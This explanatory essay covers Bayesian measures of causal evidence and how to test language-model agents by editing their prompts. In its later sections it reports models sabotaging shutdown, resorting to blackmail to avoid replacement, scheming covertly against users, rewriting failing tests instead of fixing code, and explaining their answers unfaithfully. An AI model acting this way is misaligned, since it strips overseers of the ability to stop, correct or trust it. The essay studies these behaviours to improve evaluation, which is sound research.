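With several probes, it is easier to work with odds. Each response multiplies the current odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For the hypothesis that red leads, a match multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. From even odds, after k matches and m mismatches,

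odds that red leads = 1.9ᵏ × 0.1ᵐ

Seven straight matches give odds of about 89 to 1, or a probability of 98.9%, and eight give about 170 to 1, or 99.4%. If the ninth probe is a mismatch, the odds fall to 17 to 1, and it takes three more matches to get back above 99%. With a mismatch rate of 11%, each match would multiply the odds by only 1.78, and eight matches would just reach 99%.

The analyst can check the odds after every probe and stop as soon as they are high enough. If blue leads, the chance that the odds for red ever reach 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. That guarantee depends on the likelihoods being right. Suppose blue leads but goes left 90% of the time, while the analyst assumes 50%. Forcing red left every time would then produce a long series of matches, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue is copying. Choosing the forced direction by coin toss prevents this, because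 a leading blue agent then matches half the time whatever its own preference.

Forcing red also cannot show whether blue leads or both agents obey a hidden signal, since blue ignores the push in either case. If the analyst gives all three hypotheses equal priors, a single mismatch leaves "blue leads" and "hidden signal" at about 48% each. The analyst can distinguish them by forcing blue and watching red, because red follows only if blue leads.

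### Whether a cause exists and how strong it is

In the corridor, each hypothesis gave an exact probability for each response. A more typical hypothesis is "this cue makes the behaviour more frequent", without specifying how much more. Suppose an agent shows some behaviour in 6 of 8 runs with a cue and in 2 of 8 runs without it. This result is evidence about two separate questions, whether the cue affects the behaviour at all (causal structure) and how strongly it does so (causal strength).

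Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, use two graphs to distinguish estimating causal strength from judging causal structure. In Graph 0, only background causes produce the behaviour, while in Graph 1 the cue can produce it too. Estimating strength means assuming Graph 1 and finding the best value for the cue's influence, whereas judging structure means comparing Graph 1 with Graph 0.

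The simplest measure of strength is the difference between the two behaviour rates:

ΔP = P(behaviour | cue) − P(behaviour | no cue)

Here ΔP is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum prove that ΔP is the best-fitting strength for Graph 1 if the cue adds a constant amount to the probability of the behaviour, regardless of other causes. That assumption can lead to impossible predictions. In a new environment where the behaviour already occurs in 60% of runs, adding 0.5 would give a rate of 110%.

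Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed a different measure, causal power, which is the probability that the cue produces the behaviour when nothing else does. It follows from the noisy-OR rule, with w₀ for the strength of the background and w₁ for that of the cue. The behaviour rate is w₀ without the cue and w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁ with it, so ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀), and therefore

causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(behaviour | no cue))

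In the example, causal power is 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67. The division corrects for the runs in which the cue could make no difference because the agent would have shown the behaviour anyway. In the environment with a background rate of 60%, this causal power gives a predicted rate of 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.4 ≈ 87% with the cue.

For a cue that prevents a behaviour, Cheng divides the reduction in the behaviour's rate by the rate without the cue. If an instruction lowers the rate from 6 in 8 to 2 in 8, its preventive power is 0.5 / 0.75, again about 0.67, so the instruction stops two thirds of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

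### When causal power can be trusted

Cheng's derivation assumes that the cue and the background causes influence the behaviour independently, and that their powers do not depend on how often they occur. Estimating causal power from the two rates also requires the background causes to be equally common with and without the cue. Assigning the cue at random meets this last condition, apart from chance imbalances, but does not make the causes act independently.

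The agent that copies files only when it has both a password and a tight deadline violates the independence assumption, so a single causal power for the password would be wrong both with and without the deadline. In *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (2008), Lu, Yuille, Cheng and colleagues treat independent influence as a default that people adopt until evidence discredits it. An analyst can start from the same default and test it by measuring the cue's power at two background rates. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, a single number is not enough to describe the cue.

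Causal power is undefined when the agent always shows the behaviour without the cue, since the formula then divides by zero. Cheng illustrates this with a skin test for food allergies. Her doctor scratched a grid on her back and put a food sample on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot because she was allergic to the scratches themselves, so the test gave no information about the foods. The opposite problem arises for prevention. In another of her examples, a headache drug has no apparent effect because nobody in either group had a headache in the first place.

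The analyst should therefore start from situations where a behaviour is rare when testing whether a feature triggers it, and from situations where it is common when testing whether a safeguard prevents it. If an agent never misbehaves in the control runs, its good conduct in the runs with the safeguard is no evidence that the safeguard works.

### Measuring the evidence that a cause exists

An agent that responds in 6 of 8 probes with a cue and 2 of 8 without it has the same ΔP and causal power as one that responds in 24 of 32 and 8 of 32, although the second result is much stronger evidence that the cue makes a difference. To compare the hypotheses that the cue makes a difference and that it makes none, the analyst calculates the probability of the data under each, averaged over the response rates that the hypothesis allows. The ratio of these two probabilities is the Bayes factor, which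 equals the posterior odds if the hypotheses have equal priors.

A simple version gives every possible behaviour rate the same prior weight. One hypothesis has a single rate for all the runs, and the other has separate rates for runs with and without the cue. If the behaviour occurs in k of n runs, averaging over a uniform prior gives 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For the small sample:

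- One rate, 8 of 16 runs: 1 / (17 × 12,870) = 1 / 218,790
- Two rates, 6 of 8 and 2 of 8: 1 / (9 × 28)² = 1 / 63,504

The odds in favour of a difference are 218,790 / 63,504, or about 3.4 to 1. For the larger sample, the same calculation gives about 990 to 1.

Causal support, the measure that Griffiths and Tenenbaum introduced, is also a comparison of this kind:

causal support = ln [ P(data | Graph 1) / P(data | Graph 0) ]

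Causal support differs from the simple Bayes factor because Graph 1 uses the noisy-OR rule with uniform priors on w₀ and w₁, so the cue can only raise the behaviour rate. (For a preventive cue, a matching rule allows the cue only to lower the rate.) Since the data show an increase, causal support favours a causal relation a little more strongly than the simple Bayes factor does.

| Measure | What it estimates | 6 of 8 against 2 of 8 | 24 of 32 against 8 of 32 |
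|---|---|---|---|
| ΔP | strength, if the cue adds a constant amount | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal power | strength, if causes act independently | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Simple Bayes factor | evidence for any difference | 3.4 to 1 | 990 to 1 |
| Causal support, as odds | evidence that the cue raises the rate | 4.9 to 1 | 1,360 to 1 |

The evidence for a causal link can also grow while its estimated strength falls. If the behaviour occurs in 4 of 8 runs with the cue and in none of 8 without it, causal power falls from 0.67 to 0.5, but the simple Bayes factor rises from 3.4 to 5.5, because chance seldom produces such a gap when the background rate is near zero.

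Only independent runs count towards the sample size. An analyst who runs each of eight seeds four times, with nothing else changed, will also record 24 of 32 against 8 of 32, but the repeated runs are copies, so the odds are still 3.4 to 1.

Runs without the cue are often more informative than additional runs with it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum imagine a doctor who reports that a new treatment has cured one patient, then three, then twenty. The causal support is 0.41, 0.73 and 1.29, so even twenty cures out of twenty give odds of only about 3.6 to 1 that the treatment works, because the patients might have recovered anyway. If twenty untreated patients all stay ill, causal support rises to 23.32, or odds of about 13 billion to 1. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that shows a behaviour in twenty out of twenty runs with a cue, since it might have shown the behaviour without the cue.

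### What the odds leave out

The analyst still has to combine the Bayes factor with the prior odds. If the cue is one of twenty features the analyst tried, and they expect exactly one to matter, its prior probability is 5%. A Bayes factor of 3.4 raises that to only about 15%, while 990 raises it to about 98%. For the small sample, the usual chi-squared test gives a statistic of 4.0, just past the conventional 5% threshold. An analyst who reported every "significant" cue at this sample size would therefore report many that do nothing.

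Evidence that a cue has no effect builds up much more slowly. If the behaviour occurs in half of the runs both with and without the cue, the simple Bayes factor favours "no difference" by 1.8 to 1 with 8 runs of each kind, 3.3 to 1 with 32, and 6.4 to 1 with 128. A very weak cue would produce nearly the same results as an ineffective one, so the analyst needs many more runs to tell them apart. When a small study shows no clear effect, it is better to report the range of effects the data still allow than to say the cue has no effect.

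The uniform prior on rates can be seriously misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in 3 of 1,000 runs with a cue and in none of 1,000 runs without it. The simple Bayes factor favours "no difference" by more than 60 to 1, largely because the prior puts most of its weight on pairs of rates that are much further apart. If the analyst gives equal weight to all rates between 0 and 1%, the same data favour a difference by about 1.6 to 1. Neither result is strong evidence that the cue matters, but only the first would lead an analyst to stop looking. Analysts studying rare misbehaviour should choose a suitable prior before they see the data, and check whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors.

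Some behaviours can occur many times in a run, such as an agent checking whether anyone is monitoring it. The analyst can then compare the counts with and without a cue. Griffiths and Tenenbaum give a rough index of the evidence, the squared difference between the counts divided by the count without the cue. It works best when the difference is small. Counts of 12 against 2, 20 against 10 and 60 against 50 all differ by ten, but they score 50, 10 and 2. In an experiment, 82 students judged whether electrical fields increased the number of particles that chemicals emitted. They were also less convinced by the same difference when the count without the field was higher.

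### How people judge the same data

Psychologists developed these measures mainly to explain human judgement, and disagreed about which one did this best. Buehner and Cheng showed people 16 cases at a time, half with a possible cause and half without, and asked them to rate the cause. Lober and Shanks ran similar experiments in which they held either ΔP or causal power constant. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed both data sets and added an experiment in which 108 students rated whether chemicals made mice express certain genes. The table gives the correlation of each measure with people's average ratings, after rescaling to allow for how people use rating scales.

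| Experiment | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, possible causes that produce the effect | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.968 |
| Lober and Shanks, data presented as summaries | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.994 |
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 108 students | 0.943 | 0.660 | 0.952 |

Causal support did best of the three in every experiment, although its lead over ΔP was small in the last two, and in the last one the chi-squared statistic did slightly better, at 0.965. The patterns that the strength measures cannot explain are more convincing. The 108 students gave higher ratings when an effect occurred in 40 of 100 mice against 0 of 100, or in 100 against 60, than when it occurred in 70 against 30. ΔP is 0.4 in all three cases, and causal power rises from 0.4 to 1 as the rates increase, so neither predicts that 70 against 30 would get the lowest ratings. Causal support does,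 because a gap of that size is most likely to arise by chance when the rates are near one half.

People also sometimes treat a difference of zero as more informative than at other times. In Buehner and Cheng's data, ratings were lowest when the effect never occurred with or without the cause, and rose as the background rate rose. Earlier researchers called this a "frequency illusion", since ΔP is zero throughout. Griffiths and Tenenbaum consider the pattern sensible. If the effect occurs in none of 8 cases both with and without the cause, the cause had eight opportunities to produce it and failed each time. If the effect occurs in 6 of 8 cases either way, the cause had only about two opportunities, and the result could easily be a coincidence.

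The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Their answers are closer to causal power when researchers ask how many cases without the effect would show it if the cause were introduced. A colleague asked "does the cue cause this?" may therefore judge the evidence for an effect when the analyst wanted an estimate of its strength. Analysts can avoid this confusion by asking for and reporting two separate numbers, such as "causal power 0.67, odds of 3.4 to 1 that there is any effect".

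Cheng defends another apparent bias, people's tendency to give more weight to cases with the cause than to cases without it. If the agent had shown the behaviour in 7 of 8 runs with the cue instead of 6, causal power would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. If it had shown it in 1 of 8 runs without the cue instead of 2, causal power would rise only to 0.71. The unequal weighting is therefore reasonable for someone estimating causal power, but they still need the control runs to make the estimate.

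### Too little weight on sample size

People understand that larger samples are more convincing, at least when they compare them side by side. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 20 people cards with the results of different studies in mice and asked them to rank the cards by how likely it was that the chemical caused the gene to be expressed. In three of the studies, half the mice given the chemical expressed the gene and none of the untreated mice did. Seventeen people ranked the study with 50 mice in each group above the one with 20, and that above the one with 4. When no mice expressed the gene, with or without the chemical, 16 of the 20 people correctly treated the larger samples as stronger evidence against a causal relation.

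A ranking shows the direction of people's judgements but not how much weight they give to sample size. An earlier study by the psychologist Peter White used ratings instead and found no significant effect of the total number of cases. Lu and colleagues report that sample size influences people's judgements of structure less than causal support predicts, while causal power and the background rate influence them more. An analyst who relies on impressions is therefore likely to underestimate how much stronger the evidence is from 24 of 32 against 8 of 32 than from 6 of 8 against 2 of 8.

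Lu and colleagues explain this with a prior that favours few and strong causes. For a cue that might produce an effect, the prior on the strengths is proportional to

e^(−αw₀ − α(1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀) − αw₁)

The first term is largest when the cue is the only strong cause, and the second is largest when the background accounts for the whole effect. The parameter α sets the strength of this preference, and at α = 0 the prior is uniform. For judgements of structure, the prior also favours a strong cue, on the grounds that a new cause is worth adding to the explanation only if it has a large effect. Someone with such a prior gains less confidence in a moderately strong cue from additional runs, because those runs also show more clearly that the cue is weaker than expected.

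On this account, people are not necessarily reasoning badly, since causal support is the correct standard only for someone who starts with uniform priors. But a prior that favors a few strong causes may still be a poor one for studying agents. Lu and colleagues accept that the world may contain many weak causes, and justify the preference mainly by the limits of human memory and attention. An analyst with a computer does not have those limits, and a safety test may be meant to find a cue that raises the rate of sabotage by only one percentage point. It is better to calculate the odds than to estimate them by eye, and to set the number of runs before seeing the first results.

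### Updating as the runs come in

People also make mistakes when evidence arrives bit by bit. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite two studies in which participants saw cases one at a time and gave ratings along the way. Each rating seemed to depend on the cases seen since the previous one, so the timing of the ratings could give more influence to either early or late cases. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent runs doesn't affect the final posterior.

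Suppose the first batch of runs gives 6 of 8 against 2 of 8, and a second batch gives 4 of 8 against 4 of 8. An analyst who judges by the latest batch will conclude that the cue does nothing, and one attached to the first result may dismiss the second as noise. Pooling the batches gives 10 of 16 against 6 of 16, for which the simple Bayes factor is about 1.07 to 1. The evidence is almost exactly balanced, so the analyst needs more runs.

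When the strength of the cue is unknown, Bayes factors calculated separately for each batch can't be multiplied together, because earlier batches change what each hypothesis predicts for later ones. Multiplying worked in the corridor because each hypothesis about the leader fixed the probability of every response in advance. Four batches of 6 of 8 against 2 of 8 would give 3.4 to 1 each, and multiplying them gives about 140 to 1, but the correct figure for the 64 runs together is 990 to 1. The product is wrong because each separate calculation starts again from a uniform prior instead of using the rates in the earlier batches. The easiest way to avoid the mistake is to keep one running table of all the counts and recalculate the odds from the whole table after each batch.

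## Probing language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model use tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. Each observation is text, such as a user's message, a file's contents or a tool's output. Each action is the text or tool call the model produces in reply. The analyst can change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the available tools, the files, and the earlier turns of the conversation, including those the model wrote.

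A language model normally carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text it receives, so an analyst can return the model to its state before turn twenty-one by resending the first twenty turns of a run's transcript. The analyst also has to restore any files the agent has changed since then.

Chance is harder to control with a language model than in a maze. The model gives each possible next word a probability and the program draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour. Companies that offer models over the internet often provide no reliable way to fix the random seed. Even a fixed seed would be of limited use, because an edited prompt soon leads to different sentences, and the same random numbers are then used for different word choices. The analyst therefore samples each version of the input many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs.

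A counterfactual edit is a change to one part of the agent's input, made to see whether the behaviour rate changes. Despite its name, it is used to answer an interventional question, not a counterfactual one.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b" and the rest of the script unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was relying on the parameter names, which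 have no effect on what the function does.

### Editing the input

Removing a passage is usually the easiest first edit. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model whose system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name for a tool call. Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

If removing a passage from the prompt changes the rate of the behaviour, something about the passage matters in that context, but the removal doesn't show what. If the rate stays the same, the passage may still be a cause, because another part of the prompt may be enough to produce the behaviour without it. The analyst can check for this by removing both.

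Suppose a coding agent must make a failing test pass, and in half of its runs it rewrites the test instead of repairing the program. The prompt contains the sentence "The release goes out tonight, and the client is already angry." The analyst suspects that the deadline is the cause and removes the sentence, and the rate falls to 20%. But this also removed the mention of the client's anger and made the prompt shorter, and either change could also explain the drop.

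The next edit replaces the passage with a neutral one of the same length that still mentions a release and a client, such as "The release goes out under its usual name, and the client is based in Leeds." If the rate is again 20%, the length and those mentions aren't responsible. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the anger, the analyst can write two more versions, one with only the deadline and one with only the anger, which completes a two-by-two factorial design. No replacement is certain to be neutral, since even an irrelevant remark about Leeds might distract the agent. It is therefore sensible to try several and check whether they give similar rates.

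As a control, the analyst can reword the passage without changing its meaning, for example to "We have to ship this by the end of the day, and the customer is upset." If the deadline or the anger matters, the rate should stay near 50%. If it drops to 25%, the agent was responding to particular words, and the analyst can't attribute the earlier result to the deadline. Testing several rewordings also shows how much the rate varies when nothing important has changed, and the analyst can compare the effects of other edits with that variation.

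Whether a rewording counts as a control depends on the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because a line in the prompt read "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the line read "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. "Hooked" suggests addiction, a difference an analyst might have overlooked and so treated the two sentences as equivalent.

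The analyst can also change the environment without changing the instructions. In the coding example, the analyst could keep the sentence about tonight's release but edit a calendar file to show that the release has moved to next week. This tests whether the agent responds to its circumstances as well as to the prompt's description of them. The edit cannot affect the agent until it reads the file, and some runs may end before then. Comparing only the runs in which the agent opened the calendar would introduce a confounder, because whatever led the agent to look could also affect what it does next. It is better to put the new date in a tool output that the agent receives in every run.

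### Replacing the reasoning text

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the model reads that text when it chooses the action. An analyst who can edit the text can therefore intervene on a step between the situation and the action. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, so analysts can't edit it.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a text version of a maze with a key and a locked door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move, then stopped the reasoning and made the model choose. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that went with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much text they had borrowed, and the move that went with the actual prompt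 only 0.13 to 0.17.

The reasoning borrowed from another decision clearly influenced the move, but this edit can't show which part of it did. The borrowed reasoning may describe the agent as standing somewhere else, and the model may have picked a move that made sense there.

In a separate test, Okcu and colleagues kept the model's own reasoning and added one sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. They grouped the cases by how committed the model already was, measured by the probability it gave at that point to its eventual move.

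| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Appending a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence caused most of the switches. Still, the model may have treated the added sentence as an instruction. The experiment shows that text placed in the reasoning can change the action, but not that the model's reasoning normally determines its actions.

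Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a similarly large effect in models that drive vehicles or control robots from camera images. When they replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the image the same, the navigation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. To measure how much the reasoning contributes to a decision, they also replaced it with meaningless padding of equal length:

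contribution = log P(decision | image, prompt, reasoning) − log P(decision | image, prompt, padding)

A value near zero means the reasoning made little difference to that decision. Because the padding is the same length as the reasoning, the value reflects the reasoning's content rather than the amount of text. Lin and colleagues also trained models to act first and explain afterwards. An explanation given after an action can't have influenced it, so an analyst should check the order before editing.

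### How large a difference has to be

Two samples from the same prompt will usually give slightly different behaviour rates. If the true rate is p in both conditions and each condition has n runs, about 95% of the observed differences lie within

±1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 30 runs per condition and a rate near one half, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions is 1.96 × √(0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points. A change from 15 of 30 runs to 22 is therefore within the range of chance, while a change from 15 to 23 is just outside it.

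| Runs per condition | Smallest difference that stands out at the 95% level, for rates near one half |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points |
| 30 | 25 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

With 30 runs per condition, an edit that truly changes the rate by 25 points will pass this threshold only about half the time. The true change has to be about 35 points for an 80% chance of detection.

Trying many edits creates the opposite problem. If fifteen edits do nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one edit passes the 95% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. But the analyst usually compares every edit with the same sample from the original prompt, so the tests aren't independent. If the behaviour happens to be unusually common in that sample, many useless edits will appear to reduce it.

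Karvonen and colleagues have a language model choose and run the edits. It tests 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour, with 30 responses per edit in their evaluation data. They count an edit as effective only if the rate of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed by 15 or less. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50 points. The lower threshold is less reliable, because an edit with a true effect of 20 points would show a change of 15 or less about a third of the time. "Ineffective" therefore means that the edit probably has no large effect.

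Re-running only the edits that passed removes most false positives with few extra runs. The analyst samples both the original and the edited prompt again and keeps an edit only if it passes again in the same direction. An edit with no effect has a 5% chance of passing the first time and a 2.5% chance of passing again in the same direction, so the chance that at least one of fifteen such edits passes falls from 54% after one round to about 2% after two. The analyst should estimate the size of the effect from the new runs alone, because the first estimate is likely to be too high for any edit that passed narrowly. With 30 runs, for example, an edit whose true effect is 20 points passes only if the measured difference is at least 25 points.

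Writing down a prediction before sampling also helps. For example, the analyst might predict that removing the deadline will lower the rate by at least 30 points and that rewording it will change little. They can then judge that prediction as a single test, no matter how many other edits they explore.

Extra samples from one prompt reduce the noise for that prompt only. A thousand runs of the coding example would give a precise estimate of how often the agent rewrites tests, but only for one task and one deadline sentence. To claim that deadlines make the agent rewrite tests in general, the analyst needs a range of tasks, and the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs per task.

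### When an edit changes something else

Some edits make the situation look more or less like a test. Telling an agent that its operators will delete it tonight raises the stakes, but it may also make the scenario seem staged, which may itself change the agent's behaviour. To control for this, the analyst can make an equally dramatic announcement about something harmless, or present the same threat less dramatically, as a line in a maintenance schedule. If the behaviour depends on how dramatic the message is and not on its content, the threat is probably not the cause. A separate question is whether an agent that detects a test behaves differently in real use.

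Other behaviours change with almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that named the heroine of a story "Sarah" but switched to "Anna" after small changes to the prompt. An analyst who tested only one edit would have found a large effect and wrongly attributed it to the content of that edit. Suppose four wordings of the deadline sentence give rates of 50%, 30%, 65% and 45%, and four neutral sentences give 40%, 60%, 25% and 50%. The first deadline wording and the third neutral one differ by 25 points, but the group averages differ by only about 4. The analyst needs several wordings of each version to see that the difference between the groups is small compared with the differences within them.

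### The shutdown dispute

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down. Partway through a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment, the agents received a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even when it had been instructed in advance to allow it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 among the other models that resisted.

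The finding has several possible explanations. A model might value its own survival, or training might have taught it to put finishing a task ahead of instructions to stop. The model might also be unable to tell which of two conflicting instructions has priority, or it might interpret the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, using a similar environment and mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and recorded how often the model accepted the shutdown by asking for the next problem immediately after the notice.

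| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| Instructions say in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions also say that allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

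The last version is the most informative because it changes the environment and leaves the original instructions in place. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist a shutdown whether or not it has finished its maths problems, but Gemini never resisted in this version. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, at least in this environment. It doesn't show whether the resistance in the first version came from unclear instructions or from a habit of putting the task first, since neither gives the model a reason to resist once the task is done.

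The version with clarified instructions is relevant to that question, but it changed two things at once. The researchers stated that shutdown took precedence and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. They added the second instruction because the model sometimes issued no command, apparently as a way to accept the shutdown. Some of the 16% of cases counted as failures to comply in the previous version may therefore have been attempts to comply. Testing each instruction with and without the other would show how much each contributed.

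Adding the threat of replacement to the version with 84% compliance could also have made it a more sensitive probe, because even a modest survival drive could have lowered the rate. With the clarified instructions, compliance was already 100%, so a weak drive might have had no visible effect. Even 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of about 0.3%.

The team also looked at the model's reasoning. In the first version, 33% of the non-compliant runs contained a suggestion that the notice might be part of the real challenge. In the second version, 89% did, though there were far fewer such runs. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and a player assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle. The comparison is plausible, but the percentages cover only the runs in which the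 model resisted. They can't show that suspicion caused the resistance, because the model may have been just as suspicious when it complied.

Palisade responded to criticism of its study by testing its own stricter wording, including the sentence "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." According to Live Science, resistance mostly fell but didn't disappear. o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that neither survival behaviour nor ambiguous instructions could fully explain the resistance. It thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

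Both sets of results can be correct. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, and the two groups used different wording and measures. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The DeepMind researchers counted every run without immediate compliance, including those in which the model only looked around or tried to submit its answers early, so their 93% non-compliance in the first version isn't comparable to Grok 4's 93%. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, they too found those prompts less effective than their own. This suggests that the wording explains at least part of the disagreement about o3.

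BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent check on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and measure of sabotage. With Palisade's original prompts, which already asked the model to allow a shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on the DeepMind team's, it resisted in none of 100. Chance can't plausibly explain that drop, but the new prompts changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording around the questions together, so the result doesn't show which change caused it. BlueDot Impact notes that in Palisade's data, the request to allow a shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message.

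Readers of the DeepMind team's write-up disagreed about what the compliance meant. One argued that the model probably does recognise that staying on helps it finish its task, and that clear instructions only outweigh this reasoning. Since almost any task gives an agent the same reason to avoid being switched off, he expected similar resistance in situations the instructions don't cover. One of the researchers replied that a goal that comes from the prompt and can be overridden by another sentence there is much less dangerous than one the model brings to every situation. The experiment can't settle this, because both views predict resistance under the original instructions and compliance under the clarified ones. Another reader proposed a better probe, in which shutdown conflicts with a goal the model acquired through additional training rather than with a task in its instructions.

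Another reader pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which models had no explicit goal and faced replacement by a model with the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The lack of resistance in the maths environment therefore does not reliably predict what models do when the threat takes another form.

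### Varying an agent's incentives

Palisade Research acknowledges in *Help keep AI under human control* that most behavioural results are existence proofs. They show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but give little indication of when or why it does. Someone who tries enough prompts may well find one that produces a given behaviour and another that prevents it. Palisade plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

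Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) similarly varied agents' incentives in *SchemeArena*, a study of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Each of their 400 scenarios contains an ordinary short task that the agent should be able to complete without scheming. Keeping the task the same, they added or removed long-term goals, such as self-preservation or gaining influence, and pressure, such as a statement that the agent would be replaced if it failed to make progress. They also varied the hints the agent received and the oversight it was under.

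Across five agents, including OpenAI's older models o1 and o4-mini, the explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other feature. The agents sometimes schemed with every feature switched off, but adding the goal raised the rate sharply for all five. Pressure often led agents to write about scheming in their reasoning without acting on it, so scoring only their actions would show a smaller effect of pressure than scoring their reasoning as well.

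The researchers' choice of scenarios probably exaggerates these rates. They generated many candidates, tried them on four models with a long-term goal and a light hint in the prompt, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. We can therefore infer little from the rates about ordinary tasks. The selection also makes the long-term goal's effect look larger, since it excluded scenarios in which the goal failed to produce any scheming. To measure this effect more fairly, the researchers could have chosen the scenarios without looking at the results, or re-run the comparison on a fresh set.

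The long-term goal has the same ambiguity as the maths task in the shutdown experiments. An agent that pursues a goal from its prompt is partly following instructions, though this doesn't explain why it would hide its actions from the user. A language model also judged whether each run contained scheming, partly by looking for signs that the agent was pursuing a long-term goal. It may detect those signs more readily when the prompt names the goal. People could score a sample of runs from each condition without seeing the prompt, to check whether this biased the model's judgments.

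### An agent's own account of its reasons

A language model can explain its behavior fluently and still leave out the actual cause, whether it is answering a question or writing out its reasoning. Researchers have demonstrated this by planting a cue in the input, so that they know in advance what might be influencing the answer.

In a typical planted-hint experiment, researchers add a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice prompt and sample the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes to B only when the remark is present, the remark caused the change. The researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the professor. Turpin and others used a planted cue of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models' explanations don't always give the real reasons for their answers.

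The models in that paper are now old, and more recent work tries to train models to mention a cue when it has influenced them. Hase and Potts (2026) found that one method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, success with planted hints can therefore overstate how well a method works in general. Planted-hint experiments have one known cue and one obvious effect, while an analyst studying an agent in use doesn't know which of the many features of its input to ask about.

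An explanation can also name a cause that made no difference. Suppose a model cites a professor's opinion as a reason for choosing B, but still chooses B when the remark giving that opinion is removed. The explanation is then wrong about what the answer to that question depended on. The remark may still have made B more likely, which the analyst would miss by checking only which answer is most common and not how often the model gives it.

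A model's internal state helps produce both its actions and its explanations, which might let it explain its behaviour better than an outsider could. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model to make the same predictions from the same data. The other model did just as well. Earlier experiments with planted hints disagree on this question, and larger models might do better, but so far an analyst has little reason to trust an agent's account over a careful outsider's.

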